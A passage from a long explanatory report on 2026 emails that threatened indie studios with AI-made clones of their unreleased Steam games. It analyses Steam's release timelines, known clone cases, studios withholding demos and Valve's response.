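Retellings also made the scheme seem bigger. Output Lag calls the emails "a real wave" and mentions demands for "a few hundred dollars", but it lists only three cases, and the only sum it gives for any of them is $200. TweakPC wrote that a new scam was causing unrest on Steam but named no studio that had received an email. Someone who read only the late October articles could easily believe that dozens of developers had come forward.

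The latest known coverage is a Polish article from pixelnerd.pl. By 30 October, users of the link-sharing site Wykop were discussing it under the title *Zapłać 200 dolarów albo skopiujemy twoją grę. Twórcy alarmują*. Its introduction describes accounts that had appeared in October and doesn't name a new victim. It isn't known whether more studios received emails in November or early December.

### Emails that nobody reported

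Three developers are therefore known by name to have reported an email. More probably received one, since a developer who takes such a message for spam will usually delete it without telling anyone, and a spam filter may catch it before anyone reads it. Weasel Pit mentioned other developers with similar emails, but Psicodart may have been one of them, so they can't simply be added to the count. The developer who questioned Valve spoke of small studios in general, and may have received an email or only read about the emails.

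By 28 October, nobody had said publicly that they had paid, according to Output Lag. This is only weak evidence that nobody paid, because a studio that did would have little reason to announce it. An announcement would be embarrassing and might encourage other people to send demands. The two developers whose answers are known both refused and were willing to say so.

The scheme could be worth somebody's time even if nearly everyone reacted as Mochibe did, because resending a template takes almost no effort. Steam's June festival had 4,382 demos of unreleased games. If the sender had emailed the maker of each one, and one in a hundred had paid, the sender would have collected about $8,800 in Steam items. There is no evidence that anyone sent that many emails or that one studio in a hundred would pay.

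## Whether the senders could have carried out the threat

The senders probably had no clones to release. Within two days of the first report, Furukawa had called the emails a likely bluff, and Mochibe thought his was spam. But the threat had some basis, since strangers had used AI to copy unreleased games by Kamaboko and Freya Holmér earlier in the year. 稲川 also mentions developers of simple games who posted test footage and saw several copies appear within days on Steam or Roblox, a platform for user-made games. The coverage of the emails doesn't link any of those copies to a demand for money.

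### Evidence a studio can check

The sender promised Mochibe a video of the clone. A video would have been some evidence, but a short clip can hide a bad copy's faults. A playable copy would be much stronger evidence, though running a program sent by an extortionist risks infecting the computer with a virus.

The most useful evidence is what the studio can look up without the sender's help. 404 Media investigated copyright threats from an invented law firm with AI-generated lawyers. The firm's address was the fourth floor of a one-storey building, and neither of its phone numbers worked. A studio can also check a sender's claim to be about to release a game on Steam, because Valve requires a public "coming soon" page for at least two weeks before release.

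To release a clone when a 24-hour deadline ran out, a sender would therefore need a public page that was already at least 13 days old on the day of the email. Weasel Pit reported its demand on 30 September, so a clone of *Iron Pilgrim* would have needed a page by about 17 September. A clone of *Dragon's Chronicles* would have needed one by about 5 October. Neither 松本 nor 稲川 mentions such a page.

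They may not have looked for a clone, and a clone can have a different title. But a clone meant to take a game's audience has to resemble that game, and Valve asks for at least five gameplay screenshots on the store page. The original developer would probably recognise the copy from those screenshots at once.

### Thirty days from nothing

Perhaps "ready to release" only meant that the clone was finished, and the sender had yet to deal with Steam. According to Valve's *Onboarding* guide, a new developer signs the agreements online, pays a $100 fee, and gives Valve a legal name, a matching bank account and tax details. An outside company then takes two to seven business days to verify the tax details. For their first few titles, developers must also wait 30 days between paying the fee and releasing the game, which gives Valve time to confirm who they are.

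Other steps can happen during those 30 days. Valve's *Release Process* guide says that reviewing a store page typically takes three to five business days. The page then has to stay public for two weeks, during which Valve can review the game itself.

| Step | New developer | Developer with several released games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax check | 2–7 business days | Already done |
| Review of the store page | 3–5 business days | 3–5 business days |
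| Public "coming soon" page | 14 days | 14 days |
| Review of the game | 1–5 days, while the page is public | 1–5 days, while the page is public |
| Wait after paying the fee | 30 days, alongside the other steps | None |
| Earliest release | About 30 days after paying | About 17–21 days after submitting the page |

A new developer can release a game 30 days after payment at the earliest, because there is a 30-day wait and the other steps can be finished during it. Those steps add up to three weeks if everything goes quickly, and to 30 to 32 days if everything takes as long as Valve says it might.

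A newcomer who paid the fee on the day each studio went public could have released a clone of *Iron Pilgrim* on 30 October at the earliest, one of *Circusar* on 1 November and one of *Dragon's Chronicles* on 17 November. Output Lag published its article on 28 October, so the lack of a released *Iron Pilgrim* clone by then is weaker evidence of a bluff than it looks. However, a clone due out on 30 October should have had a public store page by 16 October.

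Valve doesn't guarantee its review times, so a sender couldn't count on the fastest schedule. *We were penalized by Steam's visibility system for a delay* (Kerr, 2026) reports that the studio behind *Food Devils* complained in an open letter that Steam's review had delayed the game and that Steam's visibility system had then penalised it, though this is only the studio's account.

Steam's waiting period removes much of the advantage that AI gives someone cloning a game. Someone built a version of Holmér's game in under five hours, but a new developer would still have needed a month to put it on sale on Steam.

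However, Valve's review might not stop a clone. According to Valve's *Review Process* guide, reviewers install the game on a clean machine, check that it starts and doesn't crash often, and compare it with its store page. The guide doesn't mention comparing it with other games. Valve's rules forbid content that the publisher has no right to use, but a reviewer who has never heard of a small unreleased game is unlikely to notice a copy of it. Reviewers expect a finished game if the page describes one, but the sender could sell an unfinished clone through Early Access, Steam's programme for games still in development, as long as the page described it accurately.

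In an older case, someone took Tyson Butler-Boschma's free Superman demo and sold it on Steam for between $10 and $50, as GameSpot's *Alleged Scammers Steal Viral Unreal Engine 5 Superman Demo* reports. He complained that the seller had "somehow got it through Steam certification", according to 80 Level. The seller claimed that Butler-Boschma was a former member of their team and got his YouTube video of the demo removed for copyright infringement.

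### With an old account, or in another shop

A developer who has already released several games skips the paperwork and the 30-day wait but still pays $100 for each new game, according to Valve's *Steam Direct Fee* page. They could release a game in about two and a half to three weeks at the earliest. It could be sooner if only a developer's first few games need a page up for two weeks before release, as the onboarding guide seems to imply, but the release guide states the requirement without that exception. An established developer would also be risking an account in their legal name, and any income from their other games, for $200.

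A newcomer could save time by paying the fee, which starts the 30 days, before choosing a game to copy. They could also try to get a harmless game approved and replace it with the clone just before release, since Valve lets developers keep updating a game after the review. The studio would then not get its two weeks' warning, but players would also be unable to wishlist the clone during that time.

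Steam's timetable doesn't apply to other shops. The copy of Kamaboko's game was on Unityroom within six days of his first video. Some of the copies 稲川 mentions were on Roblox within days, and those on Steam were presumably store pages for games not yet on sale. According to 404 Media, companies often clone a popular console or PC game for phones before its developer can make a mobile version. Voodoo, a French company that several developers have accused of making copycat games, was worth $1.4 billion when the Chinese company Tencent bought a stake in 2020. But that strategy depends on copying games people already want, and most unreleased games by small studios don't have that demand.

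The emails specifically threatened a release on Steam. A free copy on another website would probably do less harm than a rival game in the shop where the studio plans to sell its own.

### What the sender stands to gain

In a hypothetical case, a sender emails 2,000 studios and one in 500 pays $200, for a total of $800. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) cites an estimate of $100 to $500 per million spam messages, so 2,000 emails would cost at most $1. Finding the addresses takes some work, but Valve requires each game to have a support contact, and many studios presumably give an email address.

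If the sender carried out the threat and released clones of the other 1,996 games, Steam's fees alone would come to $199,600. Even a single clone would use up $100 of the $800 and take time to build and get through review. Valve's *Steam Direct* page says that developers get the fee back only after a game has brought in at least $1,000, which a bad copy of an unknown game is unlikely to do.

The best reason to carry out one threat would be to make later ones more believable. If news of a released clone persuaded one studio in 100 to pay, another 2,000 emails would bring in $4,000, easily enough to justify making the clone. But the sender would have to claim the clone under a name developers recognised. Zagir Harif's name was on two of the emails, but published accounts of them don't mention the sender citing an earlier clone.

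The $200 price also suggests a bluff. Someone with a finished clone that could earn more than that would do better to release it than to shelve it for $200. They could take the money and release it anyway, but a studio that expects this has no reason to pay.

### Whether a studio should pay

A studio that pays gets a promise it can't enforce, from someone whose real name it probably doesn't know. Whether that promise is worth $200 depends on how likely the sender is to release a clone and how likely a payment is to stop them. Suppose again that a clone coming out first would cost the studio $20,000. If one threat in 50 is real and half of the people making real threats would keep their word if paid, which both seem like high estimates, paying $200 prevents an average loss of $200.

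A studio that refuses to pay still has time to act, because Valve requires a game's Steam page to be public for two weeks before release. The studio can ignore the email and its arbitrary 24-hour deadline, search Steam every few days for copies of its game, and report a suspicious page before anyone can buy the clone. This wouldn't catch a last-minute swap or a release in another shop, but paying might not prevent those either.

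### Four million sextortion emails

Mass extortion by email can be very profitable even when the threat is empty. In sextortion spam, the sender falsely claims to have compromising photos or videos of the recipient and threatens to send them to the recipient's contacts. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues studied 4,340,736 such emails that a spam filter had caught in late 2018 and early 2019. They extracted 12,533 Bitcoin addresses where the senders demanded payment. Bitcoin transactions are public, so the researchers could see that only 245 had received any money.

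They then added other addresses that seemed to have the same owners and tried to exclude unrelated transactions, for example by ignoring sums far outside the range demanded in the emails. Depending on how strictly they filtered, they counted 2,252 to 2,346 payments over 11 months, worth $1.30 million to $1.35 million in total, or about $577 each. They estimated that renting a network of infected computers to send the spam would have cost about $110,000, leaving a profit of over $1 million before other costs. A single person or group probably controlled most of the income.

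The researchers call their revenue figure a lower bound because they probably missed some of the spammers' addresses. But they also acknowledge that some payments may have come from other scams, so the true figure could be lower. They couldn't measure what share of recipients paid. The filter had stopped every email in their sample, so the payments must have come from people who received other emails with the same addresses.

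An earlier study they cite measured the response to a different kind of spam and found that 350 million emails advertising medicines led to 28 sales. A personal threat surely works better than an advert for pills, but the assumed payment rate of one studio in 500 may still be much too high.

Threatening to release a clone is probably less profitable than sextortion. Sextortion spammers can write to millions of people, while Steam has only thousands of unreleased games. Many sextortion emails also included a password, which made the threat more convincing. About half of the passwords researchers checked appeared in known data leaks, so the spammers could have obtained them without hacking anyone. The clone emails offered no comparable evidence. Recipients of sextortion emails may also be too ashamed or afraid of exposure to ask for advice, whereas a developer can post the clone email publicly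 and find out whether others have received it.

The senders of the clone emails also demanded $200, less than sextortion scammers typically do. The average demand in English sextortion emails was $745, and even in Spanish ones, where demands were among the lowest, it was $249. The senders may have hoped that a worried developer would pay $200 without much thought.

### Steam items as payment

The sextortion spammers wanted Bitcoin, but asking for Steam items has some advantages for an extortionist. Almost anyone who develops games for Steam has a Steam account, so victims can send items without learning how to use cryptocurrency. The extortionist doesn't have to give the victim a bank account or a real name, and can keep the items, trade them for others, or sell them to another player for cash outside Steam, probably at a discount.

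Valve runs the system that moves items between Steam accounts, so it should be able to see which account received the items and where they went next. It can also lock the accounts involved. A careful criminal might use a stolen account and sell the items quickly, which would make the criminal harder to identify but wouldn't erase the record of the transfers.

Paquet-Clouston and colleagues could count Bitcoin payments because the records were public, but only Valve could count payments to a Steam account. If a developer told Valve which account the sender had named, Valve could probably find out whether anyone had paid.

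If the sender sold the items on Steam's market, the money would go into their Steam Wallet, a balance for buying things on Steam. Valve doesn't accept wallet funds for its $100 publishing fee, so the sender couldn't use that money directly to publish a clone. Publishing one would also leave a clearer trail than collecting the items, because Valve would have the publisher's legal name and bank details and would invoice the Steam user who paid the fee. Someone could use a false identity or another person's account, but that would take a lot of effort for $200.

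### Threats over reviews

Posting hostile reviews is an easier way to pressure a studio than cloning its game. GRYOnline.pl's *Na Steamie pojawił się nowy typ oszustwa* describes an unidentified political group that demanded that an independent developer promote its views, and used the game's Steam reviews as leverage. The article left open whether this was a joke or a sign of a bigger problem. A group that wants to post hostile reviews doesn't have to pay a publishing fee or wait 30 days, as it would to release a clone, so its threat is more believable. But a threat of bad reviews works best against a game that is already on sale.

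## Released clones and withdrawn demos, August to October 2026

Clones of unreleased games came out in the autumn of 2026, but nobody is known to have demanded money from the original developers first. The best-known clones copied a game about looking for a needle in a haystack. By late October, several studios had cancelled or removed public versions of their games because they feared being copied, although none had reported an extortion email.

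### Five million pieces of hay

On 22 August, Nas, a developer who releases games as Studio Bitdot, posted a clip of a game in which the player has to find one needle among five million pieces of hay. The clip had about 49 million views by 25 August, according to an earlier headline linked in 焦生肉 (2026), *後追い"が"クローン"におかんむり…！？*.

The game didn't have a name yet. On 24 August, *There’s A Game About Finding A Needle In A 5-Million-Piece Haystack* (Shepard, 2026) reported that it would get a Steam page later that week. People who liked the clip couldn't wishlist the game yet, but they could already play copies of it. Another developer, twoket9, counted 14 copies on Roblox within 48 hours, according to Gizmodo's *Man Teases Most Infuriating Game Ever, Roblox Vultures Immediately Steal His Idea* (2026).

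One Roblox game of this kind has had 14.6 million visits, according to RoRizz's *Search For The Needle* (2026), a page on a site that tracks Roblox games. Its listing dates from 23 August, the day after the clip. The number of players is presumably much lower, because many people will have played more than once. Its makers changed the title in September, so it may have started as something else. It isn't known whether they used AI.

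Nas's game became *Needle In A Haystack Simulator* and had a Steam page within a week of the clip. Imitators put up Steam pages too. GamesRadar+'s *The Steam ripoff market is so bad* counted eight copycats and noted that Studio Bitdot had started labelling its own game "original". By 18 October, at least 14 copycats were on Steam, according to Parker's *Devs Of Needle In A Haystack Clone Angry It's Been Cloned* (2026).

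The studio NoGlyph released one of the clones, *Needle In A Haystack*, on 29 September. Studio Bitdot's game was still unreleased three weeks later. Parker saw no sign that NoGlyph had used vibe coding, and the game's Steam page doesn't disclose any use of AI. Grayson calls the game a handmade copy. Neither of them observed its development, but if they are right, NoGlyph made a copy without AI and released it before the original, 38 days after the clip. A developer new to Steam would have had to wait 30 of those days regardless, so AI could have saved such a developer about a week at most.

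### What NoGlyph found in another clone

On 16 October Little Field Studios released another imitation, *A Game About Needle In A Haystack*. NoGlyph's lead developer, Jahvin, thought the hay in its trailer looked like the hay in an older mode of NoGlyph's game, and searched the new game's files. Jahvin published the results on Steam, including in a post on the new game's own forum titled *STOLEN CODE FROM OUR GAME*. In that post, Jahvin admits to making a rival game and asks readers to "weigh this review with that in mind".

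According to NoGlyph, the other game contained 13 of its classes, which are named bundles of code, under the same names. More than half of the functions in that part matched, and some error messages were identical. One message referred to a shader, a small program that draws surfaces on screen, which was in NoGlyph's project but not in the other game. Jahvin later said on Discord that 39 methods with the same names were "byte-for-byte identical".

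Two programmers working separately are very unlikely to match on 39 methods and 13 class names, though they may well write a few identical short methods, especially if they ask the same AI model for help. The stray error message is even harder to explain, unless both studios took the code from a third source, such as a bought package. GamesRadar+'s *Dev who copied a popular game on Steam complains another copycat* reports that NoGlyph also said the copied code matched its demo builds of 20 and 21 September, which suggests the copyist took the code from the demo and not from the full game.

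All of this evidence comes from NoGlyph. Anyone who owned both games could have checked it, but no independent comparison is known.

Little Field Studios is not known to have replied either. Its game disappeared from Steam around 20 October, according to the update history on the tracking site SteamDB. GamesRadar+ wrote in its headline that Valve had "apparently" removed it, but the developer may have withdrawn it instead. The quick removal suggests that somebody took the accusation seriously.

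AI's role is even less clear. Parker calls the matches a classic sign of decompilation with Claude, but that is an inference, and NoGlyph's post on Steam didn't accuse anyone of vibe coding. Grayson says only that generative AI was "possibly" involved. The copied section was in a file called Assembly-CSharp.dll, where games built with the Unity engine often keep their code. Such a file usually preserves the names of classes and methods, and free tools could turn it back into readable code long before AI models could, so someone could have done everything NoGlyph described without AI.

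The clone came out on 16 October, less than four weeks after the demo builds it supposedly copied. A developer new to Steam would have had to pay the publishing fee by 16 September to release on that date, before those builds existed. Either Little Field Studios had released games before, or it had started the process for some other version of its game and added NoGlyph's code later.

Steam users had little sympathy for NoGlyph. 焦生肉 reports that some called what happened karma, and others said that one thief had attracted another. NoGlyph had taken Studio Bitdot's idea, while Little Field Studios was accused of copying code. Studio Bitdot was the one that stood to lose an unreleased game, and apparently nobody needed its files to copy it.

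### Studios that held back

In early October, after the news about the emails, tomo-mana of *Project Solaris* cut back on progress posts. Three more withdrawals followed between 16 and 20 October, around the start of Steam Next Fest.

*Drunken Goddess Reflux*, a drinking game based on Russian roulette, was the 65th most-wishlisted game on Steam. Its publisher and co-developer, Alliance Arts, had planned a public demo for 19 October. GamesRadar+'s *Devs are canceling their demos to stop AI users* reported on 16 October that the company had replaced the demo with closed online sessions for people who agree to its rules in advance. Alliance Arts feared that someone would use the demo to imitate the game quickly, with AI or other tools, and release the imitation first. Its second stated reason was that it couldn't manage the restrictions it had wanted to place on how players streamed the demo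 or posted videos of it.

Digital Sun, the studio behind *Moonlighter*, cancelled a public playtest of *ReVamp*, a tower-defence game, and planned a smaller test on its Discord server instead. In a statement, the studio mentioned recent reports that people had taken games apart, copied them and released the copies before the originals. With release still months away, it considered a large public test too risky.

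Grayson thinks both companies were probably hoping to avoid NoGlyph's fate. That may be true of Digital Sun, but Alliance Arts announced its decision before NoGlyph made its accusation. Alliance Arts was more likely thinking of the many imitations of Studio Bitdot's game, or of the decompiled classics that people had been posting since Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September.

*Spookitchen* is the only one of these games whose makers had heard of a specific copy. Two sisters in South Korea, working as YNOT, are making the game, which is about cooking for monsters. On 17 October they received a message that somebody was copying the whole game with AI, and on 20 October they took down the demo. The coverage doesn't make clear who sent the message, which may have come from the copyist or a worried fan. It mentions no demand for money and no copy that anyone had seen. YNOT told players that removing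 the demo was "only a temporary measure, not a fundamental solution" (translation by Output Lag).

| Game | What the developer did | Extortion email reported | Clone seen | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Project Solaris* | Posted less about progress | No | No | News of emails to other developers |
| *Drunken Goddess Reflux* | Replaced the public demo with closed sessions | No | No | Fear of a quick imitation, and trouble enforcing streaming rules |
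| *ReVamp* | Moved the playtest to Discord | No | No | News of other games being copied |
| *Spookitchen* | Removed the demo | No | Not known | A message that someone was copying the game with AI |

Three of the four acted purely as a precaution, and YNOT acted on a warning. Only tomo-mana is known to have reacted to the extortion emails. The others might have made the same decisions without them, so the emails probably account for only a small part of what studios withheld.

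Developers had worried about AI clones for months. In April, Lucas Pope, who made *Papers, Please*, said he was uneasy about discussing his next game in case someone used AI to steal the idea, as Game Spark noted in October.

These studios feared that someone would use AI to rebuild a game from its demo and release the copy before the original. No confirmed case fully matches that fear. Strangers copied Holmér's prototype and Studio Bitdot's haystack from clips. NoGlyph says that someone took code from its demo, but its full game had been on sale for over two weeks when the copy came out. *Spookitchen* may turn out to be a case of what the studios feared.

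### Rushing out instead

Jonah Warren instead released his game early. *Sloppy Forgeries*, in which players try to copy famous paintings quickly, came out in November, a few months sooner than planned. He had posted clips on Instagram that drew tens of thousands of views, and in May a commenter joked about copying the game on Roblox and "monetizing it heavily". A similar game called *Closest Painting Wins* appeared on Roblox on 25 June. People have played it more than 4.5 million times, according to Klepek.

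It isn't known whether the Roblox game's maker used AI. The idea of a game about forging paintings wasn't entirely new. Two browser games from 2023 had used it, though Warren had been showing his game in public since 2018. He told Klepek that copies made after a game's release were "totally fine", and that the worst part was that someone could now clone a game before it came out.

Releasing early prevents a clone from coming out first, but Warren had to drop or postpone some of his plans for the launch, and he released the game in a very crowded season. This may have been a reasonable choice for a nearly finished game, but a studio whose game is a year from completion doesn't have that option.

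### What hiding a game costs

YNOT's sisters said that players' comments were essential to making a good game and part of the joy of making one. In a closed test, Digital Sun can still learn from a few hundred people on Discord whether an upgrade is too strong. But people who join a studio's Discord server already like its games, so they may not notice what would put off a stranger. And if testers download the game, one of them can still pass on the files.

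Removing its demo may not have protected *Spookitchen* much, since anyone copying the game by 17 October had probably already downloaded the demo. Honest players, however, lost access to it.

The studios also gave up attention from players, which is harder to value in money. According to Output Lag, Marc Wilkinson of Valve said at the October event in South Korea that Steam Next Fest shows players demos more or less at random for the first two days, then recommends demos based on each player's tastes. An unknown studio with no advertising budget can thus reach strangers regardless of how popular its game already is, which it could hardly do elsewhere. A game that skips one festival can enter a later one if it is still unreleased, so tomo-mana or Digital Sun may only have postponed the benefit.

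Wilkinson also said that a game's visibility on Steam depends on how many people buy and play it, not on wishlists. His claim is hard to reconcile with the common advice to collect enough wishlists to reach Steam's list of popular upcoming games. Even if he is right, wishlists still help a studio reach likely buyers on release day.

Nobody seems to have published good figures on how many sales a demo brings. *Everspace 2* gained wishlists at Steam's festivals, but wishlists aren't sales, and Steam had promoted the game heavily. Simply comparing games with and without demos wouldn't show a demo's effect on sales, because studios that are proud of their games may be more willing to release one.

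Suppose, for illustration, that a demo would bring a studio 3,000 wishlists, and one in ten of those people would buy the game for $10. Without the demo, the studio loses $3,000 in sales, before Steam takes its share. If a clone coming out first would cost the studio $20,000, hiding the demo is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that by more than 15 percentage points. For most games it surely wouldn't, because the trailer and screenshots stay public and copyists have managed with less. A smaller reduction would be enough for a studio whose demo would attract hardly anyone, which is a real possibility now that Next Fest is so crowded.

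*Drunken Goddess Reflux* needed a demo less than most games do, because it was already among the most-wishlisted games on Steam and the news of the cancellation brought it some publicity. An unknown studio that cancels its demo may get no attention for doing so.

In *AI Cloners Are Here. Are Indie Devs Cooked?*, the marketing writer zukalous (2026) argues that developers should keep showing their games early and releasing demos, which are still the best way to make a game more visible. According to zukalous, releasing a game without announcing it first would be worse than being cloned, and a clone can hurt a game only if the game has no distinctive art style, its idea has already gone extremely viral, and other games have already explored its genre. The article advises developers of a quick, funny gimmick to have a Steam page ready and release a demo soon after.

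The haystack game fits this description well. Kamaboko's typing game fits less well, because someone copied it out of spite within six days, before it was very famous. But the rule is about clones that damage the original, and it isn't clear that this one did. zukalous also sells courses on marketing games, and so has some reason to tell developers that marketing still works. The advice about the Steam page is good regardless. Studio Bitdot had tens of millions of views before it had a page where anyone could wishlist the game.

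### A fishing game that gained from its clones

Glass Gecko Games says that clones helped its game *Scale the Depths*, which is about catching and cooking fish. The game began as a free entry in a 2024 contest for games made in a few days, and YouTubers' videos about it drew several million views. By the end of February 2025, more than 15,000 people had wishlisted the full game, which came out on Steam on 28 May 2026.

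The first known clone appeared in March 2025, more than a year before that release. According to Automaton's *The developers of a viral fishing game faced countless AI slop*, a Chinese company had copied the code and art unchanged and added ads and microtransactions. When Glass Gecko Games asked for the clone's removal, the company evaded the complaint by running the art through AI filters and changing small details. The studio eventually got the clone removed from Google's store but not from Apple's. More clones followed, and the studio stopped pursuing them and worked on its own game instead.

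The free version brought the studio its 15,000 wishlists, but it also attracted people who copied it, because it was easy to take apart and edit. In the clearest case, they copied the files directly and used AI mainly to disguise them, although headlines called the clones "AI slop".

Many of the clones advertised themselves with footage from *Scale the Depths*. According to Serpexnessie, the studio's lead artist, people saw the adverts, tried a clone, disliked it and went looking for the real game. The studio doesn't seem to have measured how many did this, and Serpexnessie also gives much credit to video makers and the publisher, Pretty Soon. Serpexnessie wrote this account after the game had come out to good reviews, and developers whose games failed after being cloned have less reason to write positive accounts.

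In the thread *Hey dev, someone stole your game* on the game's Steam forum, one user argued that a copy on Google Play wouldn't affect Steam sales much. Another user, named yo, replied that the copy had over 50,000 downloads and that some people might prefer to have the game on a phone.

### When a clone takes buyers

A clone works as an advert only if its players learn that the original exists. The fishing clones showed players footage of the original. *Closest Painting Wins* credits *Sloppy Forgeries* at the bottom of its page, but Roblox doesn't let its maker add a link, and Warren suspects the credit is mainly there to attract people searching for his game on Google. Probably very few of the 4.5 million plays led anyone to Steam.

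The copies may not have cost him many sales either. Simon Carless, who founded the research company GameDiscoverCo, told Klepek that Roblox has a largely separate audience from Steam, so a copy there won't necessarily take away sales. Carless still took the copying as a sign that the developer needs to get to market as quickly as possible. Clones on Google's Play Store may also take few Steam sales from *Fart Together*, an unreleased party game. The store had 15 lookalikes by 9 November, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Google’s Play Store is already hosting multiple clones of unreleased Steam game* (2026), so any phone version the developer makes would come out after them.

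*Donut County* is a game about a hole in the ground that swallows whatever falls in. In 2018, before it came out, the French company Voodoo released a similar phone game, *Hole.io*. *Hole.io* reached the top of the app charts and is still one of Voodoo's most popular games, according to 404 Media. It was free and polished enough to keep people playing, so they had no reason to look for something better.

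The quality of the clone matters in other cases too. The fishing clones were full of advertising and got poor ratings, which sent people to the original. *Search For The Needle*, by contrast, has a 94% approval rating on Roblox. Someone who enjoyed it and found the needle may not want to pay to look for another one, whereas a fishing game with upgrades and deeper water gives players a reason to continue. A game with one good joke is therefore more vulnerable than a long one, even if both clones are equally good.

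Studio Bitdot is in the hardest position because some of its imitators are also on Steam, have nearly the same name as its game, and went on sale before it. A Steam user who searches for the haystack game from the clip may buy the wrong one without realising it, and the "original" label helps only those who see Studio Bitdot's page. But the articles about the copies all name its game as the one they copied, which is publicity that few small studios get. That publicity is more useful than Mochibe's jump in wishlists if even a tiny share of the 49 million views leads to sales. No sales figures are known for the original or its Steam imitators, so it isn't possible to say whether the confusion or the publicity had the bigger effect.

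## How Valve and the AI companies responded, October and November 2026

Valve and Anthropic responded to AI clones in the last week of October 2026. Valve said it didn't want to tell developers which tools to use. Anthropic instructed its programming agent, Claude Code, not to recreate specific existing games. Of the two companies, only Valve commented on the extortion emails.

### Giardino's answer in South Korea

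Valve held Steam Indie Connect on 27 October with the organisers of the Busan Indie Connect Festival and the Korea Creative Content Agency. Tom Giardino and Marc Wilkinson of Valve's Steam business team took questions. Lee (2026) gives a detailed account in *Valve Responds to Developers Fearing AI Slop and Clones*, written for the Korean outlet Inven.

The developer who asked about the emails understood why Valve advises studios to show their games before release, but said the threats could make people hesitate to do so. The developer asked whether Steam had any protection. Giardino expressed regret and said he was hearing of such cases for the first time. He considered extortion more a problem for law enforcement than for a games platform, but asked developers to report cases to Valve so it could look into them and try to help.

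Giardino still hadn't heard of the scheme four weeks after Weasel Pit published its email. Only three studios had publicly reported receiving one, and perhaps none of them had told Valve. Other people at Valve may also have known more than he did.

The request for reports was the most useful part of his answer. Police who receive one complaint about a $200 demand from a stranger have little evidence to work with, but Valve could compare complaints from several studios and look at the Steam accounts the senders named, provided developers keep the emails.

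Giardino presumably spoke English, in which case his words were translated into Korean and back before reaching English-speaking readers. The two English translations differ slightly. Lee's has "We don't want to be gatekeepers", which sounds like company policy, while Output Lag's has "I don't want to be a gatekeeper", which could be a personal view. In Lee's version Valve wants to help "in whatever way we can", and in Output Lag's Giardino would like to help "in some way". The substance is the same, but neither translation is reliable evidence of his exact words.

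PC Gamer's *Valve admits Steam has an AI slop and cloning problem* makes Valve sound more contrite than the transcript does. Wilkinson acknowledged that some low-quality games get exposure during the first two days of Steam Next Fest, which are mostly random, and said many people were thinking about how to solve this. On cloning, Giardino said people had always spotted interesting ideas during Next Fest and quickly made something similar, and that AI had sped this up. According to Output Lag, Inven reported that Valve had no finished solution to either problem.

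### Community and constant updates

Giardino advised developers worried about clones to build a community, with a website, regular contact with players and an identity that people trust. He called this the first line of defence but admitted that it takes time and isn't enough alone. He also advised them to keep adding "features, personality, and creativity" to the game, so that it doesn't depend on a single mechanic that is easy to copy.

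He compared AI clones to piracy. Valve has never relied heavily on DRM, the software locks that restrict copying, and has focused on making the official version of a game the best one available.

The comparison works well for clones that appear after the original, because players can choose between the two and the developer can keep improving the original. But the emails threatened to release a clone before the original came out, when players would have no official version to buy.

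Takashi Mochibe is in a good position to follow the advice. His series already has players who would recognise a copy, and he can keep developing the combat system in *Dragon's Chronicles* for years. Glass Gecko Games did roughly what Giardino advises before he gave the advice, when it stopped chasing clones of its fishing game and went back to work on the original. The game did well, although it also had a publisher and millions of views on YouTube.

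A game built on one idea can hardly follow the advice. People wanted Studio Bitdot's game because it hid one needle among five million pieces of hay. The studio could add tools, weather or a story, but each addition would move the game further from the clip that made it famous, and some players would find it a distraction. Freya Holmér's rotating *Tetris* has the same problem. Such games can be very good without being large, and it would be a pity if developers padded them with features to make them harder to copy.

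Giardino said that continuous improvement mattered as much to a small studio as to Valve. That may be true, but Valve can pay a team to update its online game *Dota* for players it already has, while the two sisters making *Spookitchen* still have to finish their game.

AI may also make the updates easier to copy. The programmer Simon Willison had doubted that models could design a fun game. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) reports that he asked Claude Opus 5.5 to make one of his games "a LOT more fun", and it did. Within a few weeks, and without looking at the code, he had made four games that he enjoyed playing. People tend to be lenient towards games they made themselves, but a model that can make a game more fun can presumably also imitate a feature shown in an update video.

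Giardino's advice is better suited to outlasting copyists than to stopping them. AI can copy a game's updates, but the copyist has to care enough to ask for them. Most of the people who copied Holmér's clip lost interest within weeks, and someone who has moved on to the next viral clip won't keep up with a studio that updates its game for a year.

Building a community also requires showing people the game, which frightened studios had stopped doing. One developer told Grayson that no longer being able to make games in the open was "a real blow". Valve's features, like its advice, encourage studios to be open about unreleased games. At the event, Wilkinson presented the Personal Calendar, which recommends upcoming games that players with similar habits have wishlisted. It includes only games with an official release date, and announcing one also tells an extortionist how long the threat will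 last.

### Whether Steam should judge originality

Steam already asks developers to disclose generative AI used to create content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review*. *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds*, a commentary on another game, takes this to mean the final art, sound and writing, and presumably not coding assistants. If so, someone could use a model to write all of a clone's code, draw the art by hand or steal it, and have no AI use to disclose.

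PC Gamer counted 338 new games on Steam in just under a week in June 2026, and 120 of them, just over a third, had an AI disclosure. The number made mostly with AI was probably much lower, since some developers disclosed only a picture on the store page, and one mentioned AI images used only as a reference for human artists. The disclosures don't identify AI-made games very well, and they don't identify clones at all. A ban based on them would also have covered Mochibe's game, which discloses AI-generated illustrations and voices.

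A shop could instead compare each new game with those it already lists. This is feasible despite the number of releases. If reviewers spent an extra half hour on each of 338 games a week, the work would take about 170 hours, or between four and five full-time jobs. Valve can surely afford that, and its staff already look at every store page. A quick comparison would probably have caught several of the haystack games, some of which had nearly the same name as the original.

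Deciding what to do about a match is harder, because the first studio to put up a page isn't always the one that had the idea. Studio Bitdot had no Steam page on the day its clip appeared, so a fast enough imitator could have put one up first and then complained about Studio Bitdot. A reviewer could ask for dated videos and early builds, but would then be judging disputes over games that may never earn $1,000.

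A strict reviewer would also reject games that most players are glad to have. *Dota* began as a fan-made map for another company's game, *Warcraft III*, and whole genres exist because developers imitated a game they liked and changed something. It is hard to write a rule that allows the second game in a genre but blocks a lazy clone, since the two can look alike in screenshots.

A power to block games would also give extortionists a new threat. Someone could demand $200 from a studio by threatening to report its game as a clone of theirs. This would cost even less than making an AI clone, and the report might succeed. The seller of Tyson Butler-Boschma's Superman demo used a complaint of this kind to get Butler-Boschma's video taken off YouTube.

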